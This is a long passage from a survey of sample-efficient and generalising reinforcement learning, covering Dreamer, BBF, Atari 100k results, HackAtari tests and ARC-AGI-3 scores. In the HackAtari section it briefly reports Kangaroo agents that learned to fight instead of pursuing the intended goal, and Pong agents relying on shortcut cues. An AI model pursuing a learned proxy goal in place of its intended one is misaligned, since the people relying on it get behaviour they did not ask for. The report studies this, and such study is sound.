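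The first Dreamer used continuous numbers and predicted them with bell curves. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce up or down. A single bell curve has to centre between the two, so its most likely prediction is that the ball flies straight on, which never happens. A variable with separate values can give "up" and "down" a probability of 0.5 each.

With x for the screen, z for its code, a for the action and h for the model's memory of what has happened so far, the central parts of the model are:

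hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The encoder q receives the new screen, while the predictor p predicts the code from memory alone. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the screen and predict the reward.

Training reduces the errors in the reconstructed screens and predicted rewards, and also the mismatch between q and p:

Σ q(z) log[q(z) / p(z)]

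If the encoder assigns a probability of 1 to the ball having gone up and the predictor assigned it 0.5, the mismatch is 0.69. If the predictor had assigned it 0.9, the mismatch would be 0.11. But the mismatch also shrinks if the encoder makes its codes easier to predict, for example by leaving out the ball. DreamerV2 therefore moves the predictions towards the codes faster than it moves the codes towards the predictions.

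Once the model can predict codes, the agent can practise without any screens. It starts from a recorded situation and chooses an action with its policy, and the model predicts the next code and reward. An actor-critic method learns from these imagined sequences. DreamerV2 ran on a single GPU and imagined 468 billion states over 200 million frames of real play, about 2,300 per frame.

DreamerV2 outscored Rainbow and other leading model-free agents on 55 Atari games with the same amount of play and computation. Hafner called it the first world-model agent to reach human-level performance on this benchmark. He classed MuZero separately because MuZero's model predicts only what matters for the task. DreamerV2 averaged 25% when its scores were measured against human world records instead of DeepMind's tester and capped at the record in each game.

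Hafner also found that the codes were just as useful when reward prediction did not influence them, but that learning to reconstruct the screens was crucial. Later that year, EfficientZero's consistency loss also showed that a model learns too little from rewards alone.

### DreamerV3 and the first diamonds

DreamerV2 used as much gameplay as DQN. Its successor, DreamerV3, also did well with little data, although *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) was mainly about removing the need to retune the agent for every new task. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari to simulated robots.

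The main obstacle was that rewards differ so much in size. A network that has to predict rewards of 10,000 in one game and 1 in another needs different settings for each. DreamerV3 therefore predicts a compressed version of large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3 compresses large values with a logarithm, so 1, 100 and 10,000 become 0.69, 4.62 and 9.21. The agent also receives a small, fixed bonus for acting unpredictably. To make this bonus matter equally in every game, DreamerV3 divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but never by less than 1. Returns from 0 to 500 shrink to about 0 to 1, but those from 0 to 0.01 stay as they are because enlarging them would mostly enlarge noise.

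Each imagined sequence is 16 steps long, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond that point. According to the version in *Nature*, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), larger models scored higher and needed less play, so a user can make up for having less data by using more computation.

The best-known result came from Minecraft, where DreamerV3 was the first agent to learn to get a diamond from scratch, without human recordings or a prepared series of easier tasks. A player has to collect wood, make a series of better tools up to an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. The other algorithms in the comparison got no further than the iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues counted how many trained agents ever found a diamond, which is an easier standard to meet than finding one in most games.

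### Diffusion models and learning Minecraft from recordings

A compact code can leave out small objects that matter. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) found diamonds and arrows missing from the screens that DreamerV3 reconstructed in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. DIAMOND (2024) avoids this by generating frames directly with diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in a few steps. Its frames are more accurate, but it has no long memory, and in Crafter it predicted things that were not there. STORM (2023) kept the compact codes but predicted them with a transformer. Burchi and Timofte's agent uses a small grid of codes for each frame, so it can record where things are. It was the first to beat human experts at Crafter within 10 million steps.

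Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, combined diffusion with the Dreamer approach. Dreamer 4 learns from frames, in compressed form, that the program has mixed with noise:

x_τ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × frame

At τ = 0.1 the mixture is 90% noise and 10% frame. The network learns to recover the clean frame from the mixture, the earlier frames and the player's actions. It also learns to take large steps from noise to frame, so it needs 4 steps per frame where ordinary diffusion models often need 64. This makes the model fast enough for a person to play in. A tester completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside it, although its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds.

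Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first trained a model to predict the recordings, then learned to imitate the players and recognise rewards, and finally practised inside the model, which stayed fixed during practice. A penalty kept the policy close to the players' behaviour. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent that imitated the same recordings, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3, made the pickaxe in 11%.

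Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 plays poorly by comparison. But it improved on imitation without taking any actions in the real game, which is the goal of offline reinforcement learning. Murphy attributes this to a more expressive model and a large, varied set of recordings, and notes that the model generates experience more slowly than earlier Dreamers did.

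### The replay ratio and REDQ

An agent without a world model can still learn more from each real step by training on it more often. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step in the environment. DQN's ratio is 0.25, or one update every four steps, and the version of Rainbow retuned for small amounts of data uses a ratio of 1. Raising the ratio requires only more computation, but beyond a certain point it made most agents worse.

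One reason is that value estimates drift upwards, as they do in offline learning. Suppose two actions are each worth 1, and the network is equally likely to estimate each at 0.5 or 1.5. The higher estimate then averages 1.25. More updates on the same few steps spread this error further.

REDQ, which Xinyue Chen and colleagues published in early 2021, countered the drift and raised the ratio to 20 on simulated walking robots. It trains ten value networks, picks two of them at random for each target, and uses the lower estimate. In the example, taking the lower of two estimates for each action and then choosing the better action gives an average of 0.94 instead of 1.25. REDQ learned about as quickly as a leading model-based agent of the time.

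### Resets and BBF

High replay ratios cause a second problem, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A network that trains hundreds of times on its first few minutes of play fits them so closely that it later learns poorly from new data. In 2022, other researchers found a crude remedy, which was to periodically reset the last layers of the network to random weights but keep the recorded steps. The agent plays badly for a while after each reset, then relearns from everything it has recorded. With resets, an improved version of SPR could use a replay ratio of 16.

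Schwarzer and colleagues built BBF on this agent. They replaced its 3-layer image network with a 15-layer one, four times as wide as usual, and used a replay ratio of 8. Enlarging the network of the older agent without other changes had made its scores collapse, so they also strengthened the resets. BBF resets its last layers completely and moves the weights of the earlier layers part of the way towards random values:

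θ ← (1 − α)θ + α × random

The older agent used α = 0.2 and BBF uses 0.5, so a weight of 0.8 with a random value of 0.2 becomes 0.5 instead of 0.68. BBF mixes in random values this way every 40,000 updates, or about once every five and a half minutes of play.

After each reset, BBF learns quickly but roughly at first, then more precisely. Its value targets initially add up ten recorded rewards, which quickly carries the effect of a reward back to earlier states but relies on actions chosen by older policies. Over 10,000 updates, the number of rewards falls to three and the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at first and 74% later. BBF also keeps SPR's extra task of predicting its own later hidden states, and does much worse without it. It uses these predictions only to improve its network, never to plan or practise.

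BBF reached an IQM of 1.045 on Atari 100k, compared with 1.020 for EfficientZero. Schwarzer and colleagues averaged BBF over 50 runs per game but had only three for EfficientZero, so the difference is far too small to put BBF ahead. BBF had the higher mean, while EfficientZero had the higher median and beat the human tester in 14 games to BBF's 12. Matching EfficientZero is still notable because BBF uses no tree search.

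The team also tested BBF on 29 Atari games outside the 26-game benchmark, with sticky actions. These games were much harder for it, but on both sets, BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data, which suggests that its design was not tuned only to the benchmark games.

### Atari 100k scores up to 2026

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero's tree search to continuous actions, which the original could handle only by dividing each motor's range into a few settings. It samples a limited number of actions, some from its policy and some from a more spread-out version of that policy, and searches only among those.

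It also goes further in correcting stale value targets. For older recordings it ignores the recorded rewards and averages the results of its imagined simulations:

V(s₀) = average of [r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H₋₁ + γᴴv(ŝ_H)]

Here H is the length of a simulation, and the hats mark predictions. The method depends on the model being accurate, so the agent still uses real rewards early in training and for recent play.

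Wang and colleagues report these averages:

| Agent | Use of a model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Extra prediction task | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| DreamerV3 | Imagined practice | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | Tree search | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | Extra prediction task | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Tree search | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The individual game scores published for EfficientZero V2 give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23, so the last row is approximate. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for nearly half of that mean. EfficientZero V2 beat the human tester in 15 games. It scored almost nothing in Private Eye, as agents trained on this amount of data usually do, and 0 in Freeway, where most of the other agents in the comparison scored above 20.

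Later scores are hard to add to the table because the tests differ. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates, which reduces random error. They lowered the replay ratio from 8 to 2 to save computation. The ensemble's IQM was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for ordinary BBF and 0.72 for a single BBF network enlarged to about the size of all five combined.

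The ensemble's score of 0.96 does not show that it is worse than the original BBF, which scored 1.045 with four times as many updates. Within the experiment, the enlarged network's low score shows again that size alone does not help. The ensemble's lead over ordinary BBF is less certain, because each agent had only five runs per game.

Newer methods do not always score higher than older ones. *NASDAQ* (2026), which adds learned dynamics to Q-learning, reports a mean of 0.93 for its agent and 1.25 for DreamerV3. The table above lists 1.12 for DreamerV3, so published figures for the same agent can differ by more than 10%.

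All these agents learn each game separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, trained one agent on all 26 games, with some parts of its model shared and others specialised. Its mean score was 1.10, close to the 1.14 of 26 separate STORM agents, and it used half as many parameters as they did in total. Training on all the games together saved memory but did not help the agent learn them better.

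### New policies in frozen world models

If imagined practice works because the world model is accurate, a new agent should be able to learn the game inside a finished model. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this. They trained five agents in the usual way, froze their world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each. Then they tested the new policies in the real game. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21:

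| World model | Original agent | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies also did worse on Atari 100k, in 22 or 23 of the 26 games for DreamerV3, TWISTER and Simulus, and in all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues did not run DIAMOND on the full set because of the cost.

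They also had an independently trained Pong player play inside the models. The ball disappeared, reversed direction in mid-air or passed through the paddle. Such errors hardly affect the training loss. If the ball covers 4 pixels of a 4,096-pixel image, a model that leaves it out still gets 99.9% of the pixels right. Adding a penalty for errors around the ball raised the scores of new policies by 6 to 12 points for every model except STORM's, but all the scores remained far below perfect.

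Lu and colleagues suggest that agents with such poor models can play so well because the model only has to be accurate in situations close to those the agent is currently in. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the model, such as a ball that vanishes before it has to be returned, the agent does badly in its next real games, and the model is then trained on those games. A frozen model is never corrected in this way, just as an offline agent never learns that an untried action is worthless.

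On this view, imagined practice resembles replay more than training in a simulator. Consistent with this, BBF uses each real step about 256 times in training, EfficientZero about 300 times, and DreamerV3 256 times with the settings Lu and colleagues used. All three keep returning to the real game to correct their mistakes. Replay and imagined practice may therefore save data for much the same reason.

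The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. When Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training and let the original policies continue, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not, and STORM showed no clear pattern. They also trained each agent only once. STORM's results were the most extreme and may have a narrower cause, because its model often failed to respond to the player's actions. The new STORM policy scored exactly 0 in every test in 13 games. One of these was Crazy Climber, where random play earns over 10,000 points, so the policy must have been stuck doing something useless.

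Other results show that a frozen model can be good enough for training a policy if the model's data is good. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari*, Kim (2026) built models from 100,000 steps per game recorded from an expert agent. Policies trained entirely inside these models reached a median score of 0.77, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's score. But the expert had itself needed hundreds of millions of steps of training, so the method saves data only when good recordings already exist. Dreamer 4 also had good recordings, made by human players, and its penalty for departing from their behaviour kept the policy in situations where the model was reliable.

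In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), the agent uses a world model to compare possible actions before it moves, but trains its policy and values only on real steps, not imagined ones. An error in the model can therefore lead to a bad action, but the agent doesn't learn from the mistaken prediction. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it performed better than earlier methods and learned from less data.

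### The price in computation

Agents with similar data budgets differ enormously in cost. On one consumer graphics card, Lu and colleagues needed these times to train each agent on a single game, with the same two hours of play:

| Agent | Training time in hours |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 4–4.5 |
| STORM | 5–5.5 |
| TWISTER | 10–11 |
| Simulus | 23–25 |
| DIAMOND | 145–150 |

DIAMOND's detailed pictures thus took more than 30 times as much computation as DreamerV3's codes. Schwarzer and colleagues separately compared BBF with EfficientZero on faster hardware. BBF took 10 hours on half a GPU, while EfficientZero took about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 processor cores. BBF's main advantage over EfficientZero is therefore its lower use of computation rather than its score.

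Each further gain takes more computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues' ensemble scored 0.12 IQM higher than BBF but used 8 times as much computation, and the single enlarged network used 14 times as much and did worse. Where real steps are easy to collect, it is often better to collect more of them. With a replay ratio of 2 and ten times as much play, BBF matched the score Rainbow reached after 20 million steps. This took only 2.5 times the computation of the standard two-hour run.

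Extra computation can be worthwhile when collecting real experience is slow, as it is with a robot, but it matters whether that computation is needed only during training. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) used a world model to train agents for text games. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, its agent took 102,000 real steps, compared with 150,000 for a version of PPO that ended with a lower success rate. The world model needed additional GPUs during training, but the finished policy runs without it. An agent that searches before every move, like EfficientZero, must run its model whenever it is used.

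## November 2021: why agents fail in unfamiliar situations

The agents that learned Atari games from two hours of play were tested on the same games they had trained on. This was normal in reinforcement learning, whereas researchers in supervised learning usually hold back some examples for testing. Some reinforcement learning researchers had begun to test agents on levels and tasks absent from training, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed their work. Agents that had mastered one version of an environment often did badly in a slightly different one. Some failed when the only change was the random seed that set the starting conditions.

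### Families of levels and the generalisation gap

In the survey's version of the contextual decision process, the state has an extra part, the context c, which changes only between episodes. The context can affect where the agent starts, what its actions do, what it sees and what earns a reward. In a game with generated levels, the context is the number from which the program builds the level. In medical treatment it would be the patient, since two patients may react differently to the same drug. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

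The agent trains on one set of contexts, C_train, and then faces another, C_test, with no further training. With R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by their test scores, because the gap between training and test scores can be small even when an agent plays badly. An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a gap of 3. An agent that averages 5 on both has no gap, though it does worse on the new levels, and an agent that plays at random has no gap either. The gap is still useful as a second measure for estimating how far performance may fall once an agent leaves its training environment.

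The size of the gap depends heavily on how the test contexts differ from the training ones. In an example from the survey, an agent trains in simulated worlds with different friction and gravity. In some of them friction lies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is fixed at 1. In the others gravity lies between 0.5 and 1 while friction is fixed at 1. The agent might then meet these test worlds:

| Friction | Gravity | Relation to training |
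|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | New sample from a familiar range |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Familiar values in a new combination |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Values outside the training range |

New samples from a familiar range are usually the easiest for an agent to handle. XLand's test games were mostly new combinations of familiar parts. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard agent to respond correctly to values outside the familiar range. They suggest that it would need prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions, or the ability to adapt during the test. More practice in the same few worlds helps only up to a point because it adds no variety, but even a few extra worlds can improve results.

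They also doubt that any method could improve generalisation on every kind of task. An agent that learns to ignore colour will cope better with rooms that have been repainted, but worse in a game where colour distinguishes friends from enemies.

### Procgen and its 200 training levels

Procgen, which OpenAI released in December 2019, became a standard test of this kind. Each of its games generates levels from random seeds, and the seed determines both the layout and the look of a level. Usually, an agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels of one game, then plays levels drawn from the game's full range. That is an average of 125,000 training steps per level, so the agent has plenty of opportunity to memorise the levels instead of learning the game. The test levels come from the same generator, so they are new but similar in kind to the training levels.

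Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in their survey, 21 generate levels from a seed. They argue against relying on this method alone, because researchers can't use a seed to choose specific features of a level. If an agent solves its training mazes but fails in new ones, the new mazes may be larger, have unfamiliar colours or require longer routes. Researchers can't change one of these features while keeping the others fixed, and they can't request mazes larger than all those in training. They can vary only the number of training levels.

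Kirk and colleagues accept that random generation is often the only practical way to get enough variety. They recommend combining it with settings that researchers control, as in MiniHack, where researchers can specify parts of a NetHack-like level and the program generates the rest. They object to relying on random generation alone because a low score on Procgen's test levels shows that an agent has failed to generalise, but not what it found unfamiliar.

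The survey also found that some kinds of change had received little attention. The starting situation or layout varied in 42 of the 55 environments, but the reward varied in only 20 and the effects of actions in only 19. Rearranging or recolouring objects is much easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

### Which world is the agent in?

One explanation for poor generalisation is that neural networks memorise details. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, identified another problem, which would remain even with a better network. An agent trained on a limited number of levels can't be sure what rules apply in a new one, but ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to behave as if it were.

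Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map that shows where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training rewards using the map. In new zoos, with unfamiliar hand-drawn maps, it might read only 90% correctly. Looking through the windows would then be the better strategy, even though in every zoo, including the training zoos, it is worse than going straight to the right enclosure.

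The problem is clearest in a guessing game. The agent sees a picture and has to name what it shows. A wrong guess costs 1 point and the agent tries again with the same picture, until it guesses correctly. Suppose that its training leaves two possible labels for a new picture, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. These are the average numbers of guesses for several strategies:

| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
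|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | Infinite, since 40% of episodes never end |
| Toss a coin each time | 2 |
| Guess the likelier label 60% of the time | 2 |
| Guess the likelier label 55% of the time | 1.98 |
| Guess the likelier label, then switch if wrong | 1.4 |

The last strategy needs one guess with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. It requires the agent to remember its previous guess. An agent without memory can only choose the likelier label with some fixed probability q, and then needs on average

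0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

guesses. This is smallest when the two labels' probabilities of being chosen are proportional to √0.6 and √0.4, or about 0.55 and 0.45, and the minimum is (√0.6 + √0.4)² ≈ 1.98.

Standard reinforcement learning leads to the first strategy in the table. The agent can learn the correct label of every training picture, so it never needs a second guess in training and has no reason to learn what to do after a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that keeps guessing wrong forever loses 10 points, so this strategy loses 4 points on average, while the agent that switches loses 0.4.

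Ghosh and colleagues tried the game with a set of clothing photographs. A DQN agent repeated its wrong guesses, as predicted. Variants that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked through the labels in order of likelihood, scored the same in training but did better on new photographs.

A picture fully determines its label, so in the ordinary sense nothing is hidden from the agent. What the agent doesn't know is which of the rules consistent with its training is the true one. Ghosh and colleagues treat each test episode as if chance had first drawn a world M from those that are still possible. If the agent's initial assumptions about the possible worlds are right, its expected test return is

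J(π) = E[J_M(π) | training data]

where J_M(π) is the return in world M. The best policy maximises this average. The agent can see its state but not M, so the problem has the form of a partially observable decision process, and such problems generally call for memory. Ghosh and colleagues named it the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the hidden part is a matter of the agent's knowledge).

A common way to prevent endless repetition is to reward the agent for acting somewhat unpredictably. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. If the two labels had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the best agent without memory would choose the likelier one 81% of the time instead of 55%. A general bonus for randomness doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues proved that it can fail badly.

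The argument matters less when the agent gets only one attempt, because its best choice is then the most likely answer. It doesn't apply if one policy is best in every world that is still possible, and enough training levels would remove the uncertainty. But many tasks give an agent several attempts and show it when it has failed. This helps explain why Rapid Motor Adaptation and AdA, which used recent experience to infer what kind of situation they were in, coped well with new conditions.

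### Methods tried in 2021

Ghosh and colleagues turned their argument into a method called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random selection from the 200 training levels. The selections overlap, but the differences between the policies roughly indicate what the training levels leave uncertain. Each policy learns with PPO, with an added penalty for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

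One policy might go left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so after rescaling them to sum to 1, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. If both policies went left with probability 0.9, the combined policy would too. The agent therefore acts more randomly where its policies disagree.

LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball). On BigFish it scored about the same, with less variation between runs. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training to below the untrained network's, but LEEP's did not. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO and worse than LEEP.

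These results support the theory, but Ghosh and colleagues ran each method only five times and chose four games in which earlier agents had generalised badly. They also call their approximation crude. LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so even a perfect version could not do better than 1.98 guesses in the example.

Researchers also tried to keep the network from relying on irrelevant details. One approach, data augmentation, shifts, recolours or otherwise alters the training images so that the agent learns to act the same way despite the changes. According to Kirk and colleagues, several such methods raised both training and test scores on Procgen. These methods work best when the designer knows what will change, and they mostly address changes in appearance. Strong alterations can also make learning slower and less stable. One remedy is to train one network on slightly altered images,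 then teach a second to imitate it on heavily altered ones.

IDAAC, by Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus, addressed a problem with actor-critic agents that use one network for both the policy and the value function. Two levels may begin in the same way except for the background, but if one is much longer, the reward at its end is discounted more, so its starting value is lower. To predict the value, the network has to tell the levels apart, perhaps by their backgrounds. The policy should ignore the background because the right action is the same in both levels. IDAAC uses separate networks for the policy and the value, and trains the policy network so that its internal features don't reveal how far the episode has progressed.

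In November 2021, Ankesh Anand and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether planning helps an agent play new game levels. They added self-supervised prediction to MuZero, much as EfficientZero had done, and trained the agent on Procgen. Planning, the extra prediction task and a greater variety of training levels each improved its scores on new levels, and together they set a new record. These methods helped less consistently on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, when the agent had to perform a new task. A model that predicts familiar objects well can help an agent plan a route through a new maze, but it doesn't give the agent knowledge of a task it has never practised.

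### HackAtari: simpler games, lower scores

An agent may score low in a new level because the level is harder, rather than because it is unfamiliar. To separate these causes, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier or leave the difficulty the same. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. It can stop the traffic in Freeway, for example, or remove the dangerous monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo.

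They tested six kinds of deep agent, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that collects experience on many machines at once. All had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The main test covered 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes for every agent in each version and no further training. These are some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
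|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent often stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

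Agents lost heavily in the changed version of Pong because they had learned to watch the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier experiments had shown that agents use it to decide where to move their own paddle. In the changed game, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make it easier to beat for an agent that watches the ball, but its paddle no longer shows the ball's height.

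Such a habit is called a shortcut. The agent relies on a cue that works throughout training but isn't what makes an action right. Maps showing which parts of the screen influence the network don't reveal the shortcut, because in Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles.

To check that the changes made the games no harder for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants online, none chosen for skill at games. (The paper's results section puts the number at 134.) Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes, and finally played a variation for 15 minutes. The measure for both people and agents was

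change = [(new score − random play) − (old score − random play)] / |old score − random play|

where each version has its own score for random play. A fall from 100 points above random play to 25 above it is a change of −75%. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, mostly by a large amount. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Even there, people lost less than the agents did.

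Some agents were also exceptions. IMPALA's average across all the variations stayed above the level of expert human players, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but did not test them separately. SCoBots, which use decision trees to choose actions based on a list of objects and their positions, lost only about 20% overall. Agents that receive objects instead of pixels were hardly affected by new colours, but most still did badly when the rules or movements changed. Some simplifications did help, such as keeping the flying enemies still in Star Gunner, which raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031.

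Some of the human improvement may come from practice, because the participants always played the variation last and could keep learning for 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the average drop is weak evidence of how agents would respond to an arbitrary change.

By the survey's classification, this is also about the hardest test possible, because the agents trained in a single context whose conditions never varied. A network trained only on moving cars has no chance to learn how to handle parked ones, so the agents' failure is not surprising. The study's contribution is to show that agents failed at easier versions of the games, even after reaching superhuman scores in the originals.

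In Kangaroo, the change also removed the points for punching monkeys. The player could still collect fruit and reach the joey safely, but the agents did almost none of this. Blüml and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents had learned to fight rather than to rescue the joey. Agents that remain competent but pursue the wrong goal pose a different problem from agents that stop functioning.

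In October 2026, mostly the same researchers repeated this kind of test in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on a GPU, so they can change any rule, not just the values in the game's memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again scored lower under most changes, including simplifications. PPO dates from 2017, so these results don't show how newer agents would do. But the rebuilt games are fast enough to run 100 million training steps in under an hour on one GPU, which makes it practical to vary colours and rules throughout training, as developers of walking robots already do with friction and weight.

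### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games in 2026

The Atari agents each learned one game, starting with no prior knowledge. Language models bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a new game and can adapt while they play. Kirk and colleagues thought both necessary outside the training range. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, tests how well language models use what they know and adapt.

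It was launched in March 2026 with 135 environments, all of which people had solved without any preparation. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model then scored below 1%. The scoring partly explains why the numbers were so low. For each level a model completes, it receives

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%, and one that takes 14 gets 51%. At launch, the person in this comparison was the second best of ten first-time players. Later levels count for more.

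Special-purpose software did not solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in one environment using tools that people had written for that environment, but 0% in an unfamiliar one using the same approach. This resembles the Atari results, except that here human programmers did the overfitting.

Scores then rose quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps more of the model's reasoning |
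|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

In the latest results, from 4 December, the best entry in the accompanying competition scored 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The next entry was only 1.4 percentage points behind, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The competition's winning programs are open source and can run offline.

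The difference between the last two columns fits the argument about memory. In July, the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to repeat its inferences about the rules. OpenAI ran the model with two general settings enabled, one that kept its reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup. Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

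The size of the overall gain is less clear. The two scores in the table differ by a factor of almost five, but OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so they may not come from the same set of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every user and were not developed for the benchmark.

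GPT-6 Astra's September results give stronger evidence. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, its lowest score was 96.7%. Keeping its earlier reasoning therefore mattered more than how much it reasoned before each move.

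Astra also learned from fewer actions than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and compared Astra with the median player among those who completed each level. Astra took fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could solve the games. Astra kept notes on the objects, their positions and the rules it had inferred, in a compact notation of its own, and used them to plan. A DQN agent has no comparable way to record what it learns during a test, since it sees only the last four frames and its network doesn't change.

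It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were. The test games are private, but their format has been public since the launch, so developers can train models on similar puzzles. The test games would then be new to those models but of a familiar kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way.

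Ning's result is consistent with training on similar puzzles but can't prove it, and it concerns an earlier model than Astra. Even if Astra had practiced on similar games, its achievement wouldn't be trivial, because it still had to discover the rules of each game. ARC Prize itself notes that its games don't test how a model handles chance events or tasks with no definite end, because they are deterministic and have fixed goals.

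## December 2021: what rewards express and which goals agents learn

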